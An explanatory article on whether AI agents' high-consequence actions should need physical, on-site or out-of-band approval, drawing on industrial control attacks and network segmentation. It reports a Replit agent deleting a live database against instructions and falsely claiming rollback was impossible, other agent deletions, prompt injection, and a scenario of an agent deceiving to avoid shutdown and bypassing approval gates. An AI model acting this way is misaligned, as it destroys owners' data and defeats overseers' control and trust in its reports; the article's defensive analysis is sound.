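# Should high-consequence actions by AI agents require physical or local authorization?

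## Agents, control systems and the kinds of approval in question

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools. For example, an agent with access to a payment system can make a bank transfer rather than just explain how to make one, as a chatbot would. Organisations now connect agents to email, source code, databases and cloud accounts. They are also starting to use AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and furnaces. Some commands that agents can send would do serious damage if wrong. Security engineers and plant operators therefore have to decide when a command should wait for a person's permission, and whether that person must be on site or use hardware that software cannot operate.

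### From a tool call to an effect

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), published jointly with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies, lists the parts of a typical agent: a language model, tools, sources of outside data, a memory and a planning procedure. Whoever sets up the agent gives it a goal and the conditions for acting. The agent then runs without continuous supervision, and some agents start other agents to handle parts of the task.

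The model only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, which names a function and its arguments (for example, a transfer function with a sum and an account). A separate, ordinary program, usually called the harness, runs the function and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. When the function acts on another system, the harness has to present a credential, such as a password, key or access token. If the credential is valid, the receiving system does what the call specifies. It does not receive the conversation that led to the call or any record of what the owner wanted.

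In practice, then, an agent's authority is whatever its credentials permit. This can go far beyond what the owner intended, as in a July 2025 case that UT Austin's *Authorization you build* uses as teaching material. SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent on the coding platform Replit and had repeatedly told it to change nothing for the time being. On the ninth day, the agent ran a destructive command against the live database and erased the records of about 1,200 executives and as many companies. The freeze was written only in the agent's instructions, and the same credential gave access to both the test and live databases. After the deletion, the agent falsely reported that rollback was impossible, but a restore worked.

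### From a sensor to a remote login

In a waterworks that doses chlorine, a sensor measures the concentration in the treated water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps, breakers and motors according to stored logic. The PLC compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the cycle times of such loops as milliseconds to minutes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). One reason for using a controller is that people often cannot keep up with these cycles reliably.

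The operator screen, or human-machine interface (HMI), sits above the PLC and lets staff see the process and change its settings. Engineers write the PLC's logic and load it from a separate computer, the engineering workstation. Pipelines, power grids and water networks cover long distances, so a control centre uses a remote connection to collect readings from outlying sites at intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and send new set points back. Technicians often diagnose and repair site equipment over a modem or a wide-area network instead of driving out. In one of NIST's example layouts, the company's office network can also reach every control centre. That link matters here because, according to guidance on AI in industrial systems from the US agency CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, language models and agents are typically on business networks, with simpler predictive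 models closer to the machines.

A remote user, whether a person or an AI agent, can do three different things over such a connection. Reading data doesn't affect the process, although an outsider may learn a good deal about the plant from the readings. Changing a set point gives the PLC a new target. The process changes, but the stored logic keeps running, including any upper limit on the dose that an engineer wrote into it. Loading new controller logic replaces that logic. This may remove both the limit and the alarm that would have gone off, and staff may see nothing odd because the operator screen displays what the controller reports. Saying that an agent "has access to the control system" is therefore not very informative without specifying which of these actions its credentials allow.

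### What counts as high-consequence

An action is high-consequence if getting it wrong would cause great harm and nobody could fully undo it in the time available. This definition combines the size of the loss, its reversibility and the time it takes someone to notice, which often go together but not always.

The Replit deletion was a large loss that turned out to be reversible. A television production seems to have suffered the opposite, a loss that was modest next to an industrial accident but permanent. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server wiped a finished season, erasing months of editing. Losses also differ in how long they take to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email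 and contracts. An intruder who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can alter contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert, because the actions are logged under the trusted agent's own identity. A bank might recover any one of those payments on the first day, but after six months the money has probably been transferred elsewhere.

Reversibility is the hardest of the three to judge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, call an action exactly reversible only if someone has recorded the full prior state, whoever acted can already restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Posting a public message fails the last condition, even if the message is later deleted, because readers may remember it. A weaker remedy is compensation, in which a second action offsets the first. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design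 for agents that operate graphical interfaces, gives the example of sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notification.

Undoing an action can cause damage even when the undo works. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file, they erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Careful people also don't reliably agree on the labels. Waghmare and Sufi's draft classification of 536 tools that agents can call put 333 in the mildest class and 115 in the most severe. One of them then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of 148 ratings, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were more severe. The review was not an independent test, and the two attribute the gap partly to differing assumptions about who might observe an effect and who could repair it. An organisation would have to decide both before it could write a rule.

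*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing what can be undone in terms of consequences as well as commands, which seems the only sensible approach for physical equipment. An operator can set the chlorine dose back in a second, but the water already in the mains keeps the chlorine it received.

### Physical, local and out-of-band approval

An approval gate is any point at which an action stops until a person permits it. Product announcements and policy documents describe the stronger kinds as "hardware-backed", "on-site" or "human-in-the-loop", sometimes interchangeably. These terms cover at least three properties, and a gate can have any of them without the others.

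An approval is *physical* if the person gives it by an act that software cannot perform, such as turning a key switch or pressing a button on separate hardware. Apple's *Secure intent and connections to the Secure Enclave* describes an everyday example, the double press of a recent iPhone's side button to confirm a payment. The button has a direct physical link to a separate security processor, and Apple designed the link so that even software with full control of the operating system cannot fake the press. Hardware security keys, small devices that a user touches to confirm a login, work similarly, and their makers now sell them for agents too. Gliddon (2026), in *Yubico, IBM and Auth0 partner on human-in-the-loop agentic AI security*, describes a system in which routine tasks run freely and a person approves high-risk ones with such a key. Tech Times' *YubiKey 5.8 ships hardware-backed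 authorization for AI agent workflows* gives the example of one touch that authorises one change to a database's structure.

A person can do all of that at home, 500 kilometres from the valve that the command will open. The web standard for such keys, W3C's *Web Authentication*, treats the key's signed response as proof of the user's presence and consent, but "presence" means only that the user is at the key. If the key is in the laptop on which the agent is running, the request and the approval pass through the same machine, so the approval is physical without being local or out-of-band.

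An approval is *local* if the person who gives it is at the site of the equipment. That person can look at a gauge, listen to a pump or ask a colleague, and an intruder in another country cannot easily take their place. An operator who clicks "confirm" in the control room is giving local approval. But if an intruder controls the computer behind the operator screen, the figures on the screen may be false, and a program on that computer could produce the click without the operator, because the click is an ordinary software event. Even if a plant's rules allow only on-site staff to approve actions, its equipment may accept the same approval from anywhere.

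An approval is *out-of-band* if it travels through a separate channel from the agent's request. The term comes from login security, where NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* defines an out-of-band device as one that the user controls and that communicates over an independent second channel. Phone apps, text messages and voice calls can qualify, but email does not. A manager could therefore give out-of-band approval for a valve change from another country by tapping a phone app, and malicious software on the phone might be able to produce the same tap. NIST also accepts two channels that end on a single device, provided the device does not leak information between them without the user's participation. An agent with control of the phone would break that condition.

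Some gates have all three properties. For example, a technician who turns a key switch on the controller's cabinet is on site, performs an act that no program can perform, and sends the permission over a wire that did not carry the agent's request.

### Four sources of a wrong command

How much each property helps depends on why the command is wrong. The simplest reason is *agent error*, in which the model misreads the task or picks the wrong target. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case involving Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That rate, more than 460 files a second, is too fast for anyone watching to intervene, but a person who had seen an accurate description of the command beforehand could have refused it.

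*Planted instructions* are harder to detect. A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so it can treat a sentence in a web page or an email as an instruction. Exploiting this is known as prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a phishing email that induces an email-monitoring agent to download malicious software. The attacker may also influence the explanation that the agent gives to the approver.

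With a *stolen account*, the agent may have done nothing wrong. Agents identify themselves with keys and tokens, which thieves can take when an organisation never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them badly. The thief then sends commands in the agent's name. If the approver's password was stolen too, the thief can also pass any approval gate that relies on it.

The last source is an agent *pursuing aims its owner did not set*. The Directorate's example is an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. The same guidance warns that some AI systems have shown a capacity for strategic deception, and that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. Unlike in a case of plain error, the approval gate can become an obstacle to the agent's goal, and the agent may look for a way round it.

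Real incidents will not always fit one category. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it. This case is closest to planted instructions, although nobody hid text in a document or stole an account. The distinction is still useful because requiring a touch on a hardware key stops a thief who has only a copied password, but not an attacker who uses a false description to persuade the key's rightful owner to touch it.

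### The case for and against requiring someone on site

The argument for mandatory local authorization starts from the fact that an agent, or an intruder using its account, can send commands to hundreds of sites within minutes but cannot be physically present at any of them. Requiring a person on site limits how much can go wrong at once and leaves the decision to someone who can check the request against the equipment. In their industrial guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate caution that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. On this view, a person should be involved before the command is sent, especially when the damage could not be repaired.

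Requiring on-site approval adds delay and cost. Many sites have no permanent staff, so a command to shut off a leak may have to wait for a technician to drive there. The person on site may also know less than a specialist elsewhere, or may approve out of habit. Critics can also argue that a hardware key used remotely, or an interlock (a device or circuit that prevents an unsafe state automatically, whoever gives the command), might provide much of the protection without the trip. "On site" also has no useful meaning for many agent actions. Payment systems and customer databases run in a provider's data centre, where the nearest technician can't tell whether a transaction is right.

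## How remote commands have disrupted industrial plants

Outsiders were sending harmful commands to pumps and circuit breakers long before anyone connected an AI agent to them. No agent sent the commands in those attacks, but they are the best public evidence on whether a person on site would help. They are relevant to agents because a command sent with a valid password can open a breaker whether it comes from an intruder or from an agent that has misread its task. The important details of each attack are how the commands reached the plant, what they could change there, what limited the damage, and whether local or physical approval would have changed the outcome.

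### Maroochy Shire, 2000

Maroochy Shire, a district about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, Australia, controlled its 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. A small computer at each station started and stopped the pumps on instructions from a central computer and sent back alarms. Vitek Boden supervised the system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, until he resigned in December 1999. The shire council then turned him down for a job. Abrams and Weiss report in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* that on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April 2000, Boden drove around the district with stolen radio equipment and a laptop, sending commands to the stations.

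The network had no security defences. Any device could pass for a station if it transmitted on the right frequency, ran the contractor's configuration software and gave that station's identification number. This let Boden stop pumps, change a station's settings and keep alarms from reaching the central computer.

For weeks the council attributed the faults to installation errors. Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software, but this did not help. The system kept no record of its radio traffic that might have shown the cause. A Hunter Watertech employee, Mr Yager, then began logging the messages and found that the corrupt ones seemed to come from station 14. He went to the station, found it working properly with no sign of tampering, and concluded that another device was using its number. Yager gave the real station a new number so that he could recognise the false messages, but the intruder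 soon switched numbers too.

By March the central computer could no longer control the system properly, so the council sent workers out to run the pumps by hand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) on the attack calls this workaround insufficient. On 26 March a station overflowed, and about 800,000 litres of untreated sewage ran through more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area and into a tidal canal. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident and Hunter Watertech more than A$500,000. Police stopped Boden's car on the night of 23 April, about an hour after an intrusion disabled alarms at four stations. The accumulated problems kept faults above normal until October. Boden received a two-year prison sentence. According to the court database Queensland Judgments, an appeal court set aside six of his convictions in 2002 but left the sentence in place.

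A confirmation step in the control room would not have stopped Boden, because his commands did not pass through it. A physical switch in each station's cabinet could have prevented him from changing the settings. Requiring someone to operate that switch every time a pump started or stopped would have been impractical, since the sewers carried an average of 35 million litres a day and the council found that field workers could not keep up by hand. Boden's own position also complicates the idea of local authorization, because he was often close to the equipment when he attacked it, and a few months earlier he would have been an obvious person to hold the key to such a switch.

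### The Ukrainian power distributors, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine and cut off about 225,000 customers. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* draws on interviews that an American team held with staff at six Ukrainian organisations. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of each other. The team could not examine the technical evidence for itself, but SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the attack as confirmed, partly on the basis of technical data that SANS staff had seen. (SANS is a security training institute, and E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre.)

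The attackers had been inside the Ukrainian power companies' office networks for more than six months and had stolen staff passwords there. They entered the control systems through the companies' own remote connections, which apparently required only a username and password. They could then do anything a dispatcher could do from a control-room screen, including opening breakers at substations across a region. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that staff watched cursors move across their screens as substations went off, and that the attackers changed the passwords to keep them out. SANS and E-ISAC give a total of at least 27 substations but consider it too low, and their own summary lists 30 at a single company, Kyivoblenergo, all off for three hours.

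The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They wiped workstations, scheduled a cut in the companies' backup power and corrupted the devices that relay commands from the control room to the substations. With those devices corrupted, an operator who regained a workstation still could not have closed the breakers from it. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, an entry in a cyber-law database, records that operators on site had to restore the substations by hand. Most places had power again in less than six hours. The companies then stayed in manual mode for months because they could not trust their networks, according to Sobczak and Behr.

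This blackout was limited because crews could reach the substations and still operate the equipment there by hand. Mild weather for December also helped. The same attack would probably have caused a much longer outage at a distributor that had replaced its field crews with remote control.

Whether an approval gate would have prevented the blackout depends on where the approver acts. SANS and E-ISAC proposed software that asks the operator to confirm before a breaker opens, or that limits each workstation to one part of the network. But the intruders already controlled the workstations and could have clicked the confirmation themselves. SANS and E-ISAC also expected attackers to get around such limits by sending commands straight to the equipment. Requiring a person at the substation would have stopped the intruders from opening breakers remotely, but dispatchers would also have had to send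 a crew to isolate a damaged line.

As a middle course, CISA recommended that staff open each remote-access session themselves, for a limited time, under a procedure like the one maintenance workers use to lock off a machine's power before reaching into it. This takes one approval per session instead of one per breaker. Dispatchers who were expecting no remote session that afternoon would presumably have refused to open one, provided the control for opening the connection was not on a computer the attackers had already taken over.

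### Oldsmar, 2021

The events at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been an attack, although American officials cited them for two years as a warning about remote access.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) gives the original account of the incident at the Oldsmar water plant, which serves 15,000 customers. On the morning of 5 February 2021, an operator saw his cursor move but was not concerned because supervisors often viewed the system remotely. At 1.30 p.m. the cursor moved again, and the set point for sodium hydroxide, or lye, rose from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The plant uses lye to control acidity, but that concentration could burn or kill anyone who drank the water. The operator changed the setting back immediately. City officials said that the lye would have taken 24 to 36 hours to affect the supply, and the plant had alarms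 for dangerous chemical levels. On this account, the intruder used TeamViewer, a remote-control program, probably with a password that several staff shared.

The control software accepted a lye setting more than 100 times the usual one. The plant's groundwater varies, so its operators needed a wide range of settings, and the permitted range evidently included that value.

Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference of public administrators in March 2023 that it was a "non-event". In Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error*, he attributes it to an employee who clicked on the wrong buttons and then reported the mistake, which took two minutes to resolve. He also said that the FBI had reached the same conclusion. In its statement for CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment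 plant?*, however, the FBI said publicly only that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. ABC Action News reported that the FBI also thought an employee was the likely cause, but an FBI spokesperson gave it the same limited statement. The county sheriff's office said in 2023 that its investigation was still open.

WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, suggested early on that a typing error could have produced the figure of 11,100. According to CyberScoop, the suggestion was that an operator who meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 might have typed the new digits without deleting the old zeros. Typing 111 this way gives 11,100.

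If an intruder changed the dose, requiring someone in the plant to admit each remote session would probably have kept the intruder out. Requiring on-site staff to confirm large changes would have let the operator reject this one before it took effect. Instead, he reversed it just afterward, because he happened to be looking at the screen.

If an employee made a typing error, local authorization would have added nothing, because the employee was already on site, authorized to approve the change and looking at the right screen. A second person might have caught the error. An upper limit in the controller would have rejected 11,100 whether an employee or an intruder entered it. An AI agent that enters a wrong figure would resemble the employee more than the intruder, so the employee-error account may be more useful for designing agent approvals.

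Neither version is strong evidence that the town needed an approval gate. The process was slow, the plant had alarms, and the operator had at least a day to correct the setting.

### The Unitronics controllers, from November 2023

In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers, which American agencies link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, began breaking into US-based controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics. By January 2024 the group had compromised at least 75 devices, including at least 34 in water and wastewater, according to the December 2024 update of CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023). The controllers were on the open internet and had either the factory password or none.

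Anyone who connected to the controller could replace its program. The attackers erased the program and loaded one with no inputs or outputs, so the controller could no longer run the equipment attached to it. They put a political message on the screen where staff would normally read measurements. They also changed the device's name and settings so that its owners could not reconnect remotely.

CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023) reports that staff at one municipal water authority immediately took the system offline and switched to manual operation. CISA knew of no risk to the town's drinking water. The effects elsewhere are harder to judge because the agencies counted compromised controllers, which may or may not have interrupted service.

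A controller that accepts new logic only after someone operates a switch on its case would have kept its program. Operating the switch would have required few extra trips, since plants change controller logic far less often than they change set points. But a strong password would also have kept this group out, as would disconnecting the controller from the internet, and CISA recommended both. The incident is good evidence that remote authority over controller logic is dangerous when almost nothing protects it, but much weaker evidence of what on-site approval would add at a plant that already protects its remote access well.

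### A Norwegian dam and Polish energy sites, 2025

In April 2025, intruders used a remote control system to open a valve at a dam in Bremanger, on Norway's west coast. Water ran out for hours before anyone noticed. No one was injured, and the river could easily handle the extra flow. Norway's police security service later attributed the attack to pro-Russian hackers.

The remote system could evidently open the valve without approval from anyone at the dam. If opening it fully had required someone to act at the valve itself, the intruders would have had to send a person there. The same rule could delay the owner's staff if they needed to release water while a storm had closed the road. An alarm for unexpected flow would not have prevented the release, but it would have cost less and might have helped staff stop it much sooner.

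In late December 2025, attackers damaged control and communications equipment at wind and solar sites in Poland. Grid operators lost remote contact with the sites, which kept generating power because the turbines and panels did not need the connection to run. The attackers also tried to destroy data at a heat and power plant but did not interrupt its supply.

Requiring approval for operating commands would not have prevented most of this, because the attackers overwrote the software inside the devices instead of trying to run the equipment. The attackers in Ukraine had done the same with the relays to the substations. A physical authorization requirement would also have had to cover software updates to the communications equipment. An organisation could easily leave these off a list of dangerous commands because an update does not move a valve or a breaker.

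### The 2026 campaign against US controllers

The Unitronics attackers had made their presence obvious, but the intruders in a campaign that American agencies disclosed in 2026 made some of their changes in ways that staff might not see. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), issued with six other agencies on 7 April and updated on 22 July, attributes the campaign to a group affiliated with Iran. The group had been disrupting controllers in local government, water and energy since at least March 2026. Some of the internet addresses the agencies associate with it date back to January 2025. The agencies think the recent escalation was probably a response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel.

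The July update extended the warning beyond Rockwell Automation controllers to those from Schneider Electric, Siemens and potentially other manufacturers. The attackers looked for badly configured controllers reachable from the internet. They then connected with the manufacturers' programming software, which gave them the same power over the control logic as an engineer. In one reported case, they also installed remote-access software on the victim's modems.

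A project file holds a controller's logic and settings. The attackers copied these files, and the FBI and CISA later found that the attackers had changed or deleted parts of the logic. They also changed reusable blocks of code, where one change can affect every part of a program that calls the block. The attackers also falsified data on operator screens.

Some of the changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could enter an unsafe state without stopping automatically or alerting staff. At one American site, the attackers loaded a project file that kept the logic for running downstream equipment but added instructions that overrode the part responsible for safe operating limits. Attackers had targeted protective functions before, notably in the 2017 Triton attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers, but here the attackers reached such functions through controllers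 exposed to the internet.

The agencies have published little about the resulting harm. They report disruptions in several sectors and, in a few cases, operational disruption and financial loss. They do not name or count the victims, and they mention no injuries. They also do not say whether a process left its safe range or what would have brought it back. Some of the damage from such campaigns lasts. According to the FBI and its partners, malicious logic from the Unitronics attacks was still being found in 2026.

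This campaign is the best evidence in the record for requiring physical authorization of changes to controller logic, because the attackers were able to disable shutdowns and alarms remotely. The agencies' immediate advice includes using the physical mode switch, on controllers that have one, to block remote changes. A strict rule would be hardest on sites that rely on outside contractors. The agencies acknowledge that some service providers may depend on internet connections to monitor and maintain equipment, and under such a rule those providers would have to travel to the site or find a trusted person there.

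The same campaign weakens the case for local approval of ordinary operating commands. With false readings on the screen and the alarms disabled, an operator might reasonably approve a dangerous set point unless a gauge independent of the compromised controller showed that the readings were wrong. Repairs pose a similar problem. The FBI and its partners warn that backups can also contain malicious logic, so whoever authorises a restoration has to know what the correct program looks like or have a reliable copy to compare it with.

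### AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, issued with four other agencies in August 2026, describes attackers using AI-generated scripts that pose as legitimate monitoring software and can read and alter a controller's memory, settings and logic. The unnamed attackers use internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers in the United States that are exposed or poorly protected. They have mainly targeted manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings. The targeted models include some safety controllers.

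The agencies call this an active threat, but the attackers they describe are doing reconnaissance and developing capabilities. The attackers have read and written data on controllers, possibly to test their tools or prepare for later disruption. The agencies do not report that the scripts have disrupted any plant.

According to the NSA and its partners, AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to produce a working attack. More people may therefore be able to attempt attacks that only a few groups have carried out so far, and they may target exposed controllers that attackers previously overlooked. AI does not change the authority an attacker gains by connecting to a controller or the effect of a physical switch. The advisory reports that AI helped people write code, so it provides no evidence about how AI agents behave when a plant gives them legitimate access.

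### The cases compared

Oldsmar has two rows in the table because the value of on-site approval depends on which account is right. The last column compares on-site approval with each plant's existing protections, which were often very poor.

| Case | How the commands arrived | What the sender could do | What limited the harm | Would physical or local approval have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy Shire, 2000 | Radio, with a former contractor's stolen equipment | Stop pumps, change settings, suppress alarms | Field crews (only partly), message logging, an arrest | Yes for settings; impractical for every pump command |
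| Ukraine, 2015 | The companies' remote connections, with stolen passwords | Open breakers as a dispatcher could | Crews restored substations by hand | Yes at the substation, at a high cost in speed; a click on the workstation would have failed |
| Oldsmar, 2021, if an intrusion | Remote-desktop software, probably with a shared password | Change the lye set point | An operator reversed it; the process was slow | Probably, if on-site staff had to admit the session or confirm the change |
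| Oldsmar, 2021, if an employee's error | The plant's own operator screen | Change the lye set point | The employee corrected it | No, unless a second person had to approve |
| Unitronics, 2023–24 | Open internet, with a factory password or none | Replace controller logic, lock out owners | Manual operation at one water authority | Yes for logic changes, but so would a strong password |
| Bremanger, 2025 | The dam's remote control system | Open a valve | The river could take the flow; staff eventually noticed | Yes, with possible delay in an emergency |
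| Poland, 2025 | Remote access to site equipment | Damage control and communications devices | Sites could generate without the connection | Only if it covered software updates to the devices |
| US controllers, 2026 | Open internet, with engineers' programming software | Change logic, disable shutdowns and alarms, falsify screens | Not published | Yes for logic changes; doubtful for set points if the approver relied on the screen |
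| Siemens controllers, 2026 | Exposed or poorly protected controllers, with AI-generated scripts | Read and alter data, settings and logic | No disruption reported | It could block logic changes, but not the reading of data |

These cases cannot show how often on-site approval would prevent harm, because a failure enters the record only if someone notices it, traces it to a command and publishes the finding. Maroochy's council blamed its own installation for weeks, and might have continued to if the contractor had not started logging the radio traffic. SANS and E-ISAC observe that victims very rarely release their internal logs. They also warn that industrial companies blame malware for ordinary reliability problems. Attackers make false claims too, as CyberAv3ngers did about several attacks in Israel that had not happened. Even careful surveys leave out much of what matters for AI agents.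 *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Water Sector* (2020) covers only disclosed, documented and malicious incidents, which excludes honest typing errors. Failures that local control prevented are almost always missing, since probably nobody would publish a report about a technician who found a request odd and declined to turn the key. The harm caused by requiring on-site approval is just as poorly documented. If a pump burns out while the command to stop it waits for someone to arrive, the owner may record it as a mechanical fault.

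## Network segmentation and one-way links

Most of the attackers in these cases sent their commands over connections that the plant's owner could have closed or limited. The standard way to do this is segmentation, dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them. For an owner considering an agent, segmentation determines whether the agent's commands can reach the equipment at all, before anyone is asked to approve them.

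### From an office computer to a controller

Suppose an engineer at a water company's head office wants to raise the chlorine set point at a treatment works 40 kilometres away. On an undivided network, she or an AI agent running on her computer could send the new value straight to the PLC. The PLC would probably accept it, because most industrial networks run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide by CISA and four other US agencies and departments.

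Designers usually begin by sorting a company's computers by how close they are to the physical process. The best-known scheme is the Purdue model. In the version on the industry website IoT Worlds, sensors and valves are at Level 0, PLCs at Level 1 and operator screens at Level 2. Level 3 holds services for the whole site, such as the historian, a database of past readings. Office computers are at Level 4, and the internet and outside partners are at Level 5. NIST advises using firewalls, which pass or block traffic according to rules, to allow connections only between neighbouring levels. The engineer's computer at Level 4 then can't contact the PLC or even the operator screen.

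Her command has to go through a buffer network between the office and the plant, with a firewall on each side. Engineers call this network a demilitarised zone (DMZ) and often label it Level 3.5. Any computer that both sides need to reach goes in the DMZ, so an intruder who takes one over still has to get through another firewall.

One of the computers in the DMZ is an intermediate host, also called a jump host. CISA recommends making it the only entry point for remote access. The engineer logs in with a password and a second factor, such as a code from a separate device, then controls the host remotely. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the security standards for the American grid. Its *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-005-7* (2020) explains that the engineer's computer needs only the protocol that controls the host's screen,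 so the firewall can block everything else. This shields the plant's equipment from weaknesses in her laptop. A stolen password of the kind used in Ukraine is also useless without the second factor.

The host does not protect against all malicious software on the laptop. Software that controls the laptop's screen and keyboard could wait until the user has logged in and then use the session. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, issued in January 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with agencies from six other countries, therefore advises that the device used for administration be trusted at least as much as the system it manages.

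From the jump host, the command passes through the second firewall and enters the plant. Here many designers follow IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security. They group equipment with similar security needs into *zones* and allow communication between zones only over controlled paths called *conduits*. Zones allow finer divisions than the Purdue levels alone. The dosing controllers and the emergency shutdown system might both be at Level 1, but a designer can put them in separate zones and give the jump host a conduit only to the dosing controllers.

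Some firewalls also examine the contents of messages. NCSC describes deep packet inspection, in which the firewall interprets the industrial command inside each message and can allow requests to read data while blocking requests to change it. NCSC also recommends checking values against expected bounds, including at the connection in front of a PLC. CISA mentions separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a controller. With these controls, the engineer could change the chlorine set point within a stated range but could not load new controller logic. Inspection is harder if the traffic is encrypted, because the firewall then has to decrypt it and becomes a valuable target.

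NIST warns that firewalls and other boundary devices don't stop an intruder who is already inside a zone from moving between its machines. In an example from NCSC, a contractor who connects to an undivided plant network to service one piece of equipment can reach every other device on it. A plant can reduce this risk by dividing zones further, even to the point where a sensor may communicate only with its own controller.

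Outgoing traffic needs rules too, because malicious software that gets into a controller or workstation usually has to contact its operator outside the network for instructions. NERC expects companies to know which outside systems their equipment needs to communicate with, so that the firewall can block the rest.

### Access for contractors

Contractors often need the same route as the engineer, but only for a few hours a year. NCSC recommends that they connect to a broker in the DMZ that relays the session to the equipment. The plant should open the connection to the broker, so that no port at the plant accepts connections from outside. The owner turns access on when a job requires it and off afterwards. CISA reports that operators frequently limit contractors to set maintenance windows in this way.

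A time limit greatly reduces how long a stolen contractor password is useful, and requiring someone at the plant to open the session gives them a chance to ask why the contractor needs to connect. Neither does much about what happens during the session unless the plant also records it or restricts which commands can be sent. CISA cautions that this access has to be prompt, because staff who can't get it in time may set up unofficial, unmonitored connections.

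A plant could fit an agent into this arrangement fairly easily by opening a two-hour session for it to tune a controller and closing the session when the work is done. But an agent can send thousands of commands in two hours, so one approval covers far more commands than it would for a human contractor.

### How one-way gateways work

A one-way gateway, or data diode, sends data out of the plant and cannot let any in. In a common design, an optical fibre runs from a light source on the plant's side to a light sensor on the office side. The office side has no light source, so its computers cannot send a signal back along the fibre. A firewall's rules can also enforce one-way flow, but an administrator can change them by mistake, or an intruder on purpose. NCSC points out that a configuration error cannot restore the return path when a diode is used.

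Most network connections depend on replies, in which the receiver confirms what has arrived and requests anything missing. A data diode can't carry those replies, so the sender has to use a protocol that doesn't wait for them, and it gets no indication of whether the data arrived.

Plants most commonly use one-way links to copy the historian. The plant sends its readings through the gateway to a second historian in the DMZ, and office staff query the copy. They can study pump wear or chemical use without connecting to the systems that control the pumps. Plants also export security logs this way. NCSC suggests that a plant that has to disconnect from outside networks during an attack may be able to keep these links running, so that staff elsewhere can still monitor the process.

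An outward-only gateway rules out remote control. An engineer at head office cannot use it to change the set point, log in to a workstation, silence an alarm or install an update, regardless of her credentials or the urgency. This suits a plant with operators on site around the clock, but not the remote pumping stations and substations discussed earlier, where staff at a control centre start pumps and open breakers all day. Such sites can send some of their data through a gateway, but they need another connection for commands, with all the protections described above.

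Owners sometimes install two diodes, one in each direction, with software on the plant's side to process what comes in. NCSC calls this an anti-pattern, a design to avoid. Commands can enter the plant again, and its safety depends on the software that reads them. NCSC prefers a cross-domain solution, in which hardware verifies the structure of incoming content before any software on the trusted side handles it. A single diode can also point inward, for example to feed logs to an isolated monitoring network. Knowing that a plant has a data diode is therefore little assurance unless the owner also specifies the diode's direction and lists the plant's other connections.

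Those other connections include USB drives and similar media that people carry in by hand. CISA treats these media as a significant route of attack because isolated plants rely on them to move files.

An outward-only gateway on every connection is the strictest form of local authorization, since every command has to start inside the plant. But it does not require a person to give the command. An agent running on a server inside the plant could also send one.

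### What the law requires

Segmentation rules are strictest for electricity. In the United States, NERC writes the standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves and can enforce them. The standards classify control systems as high, medium or low impact, according to how much their failure or misuse would harm the grid.

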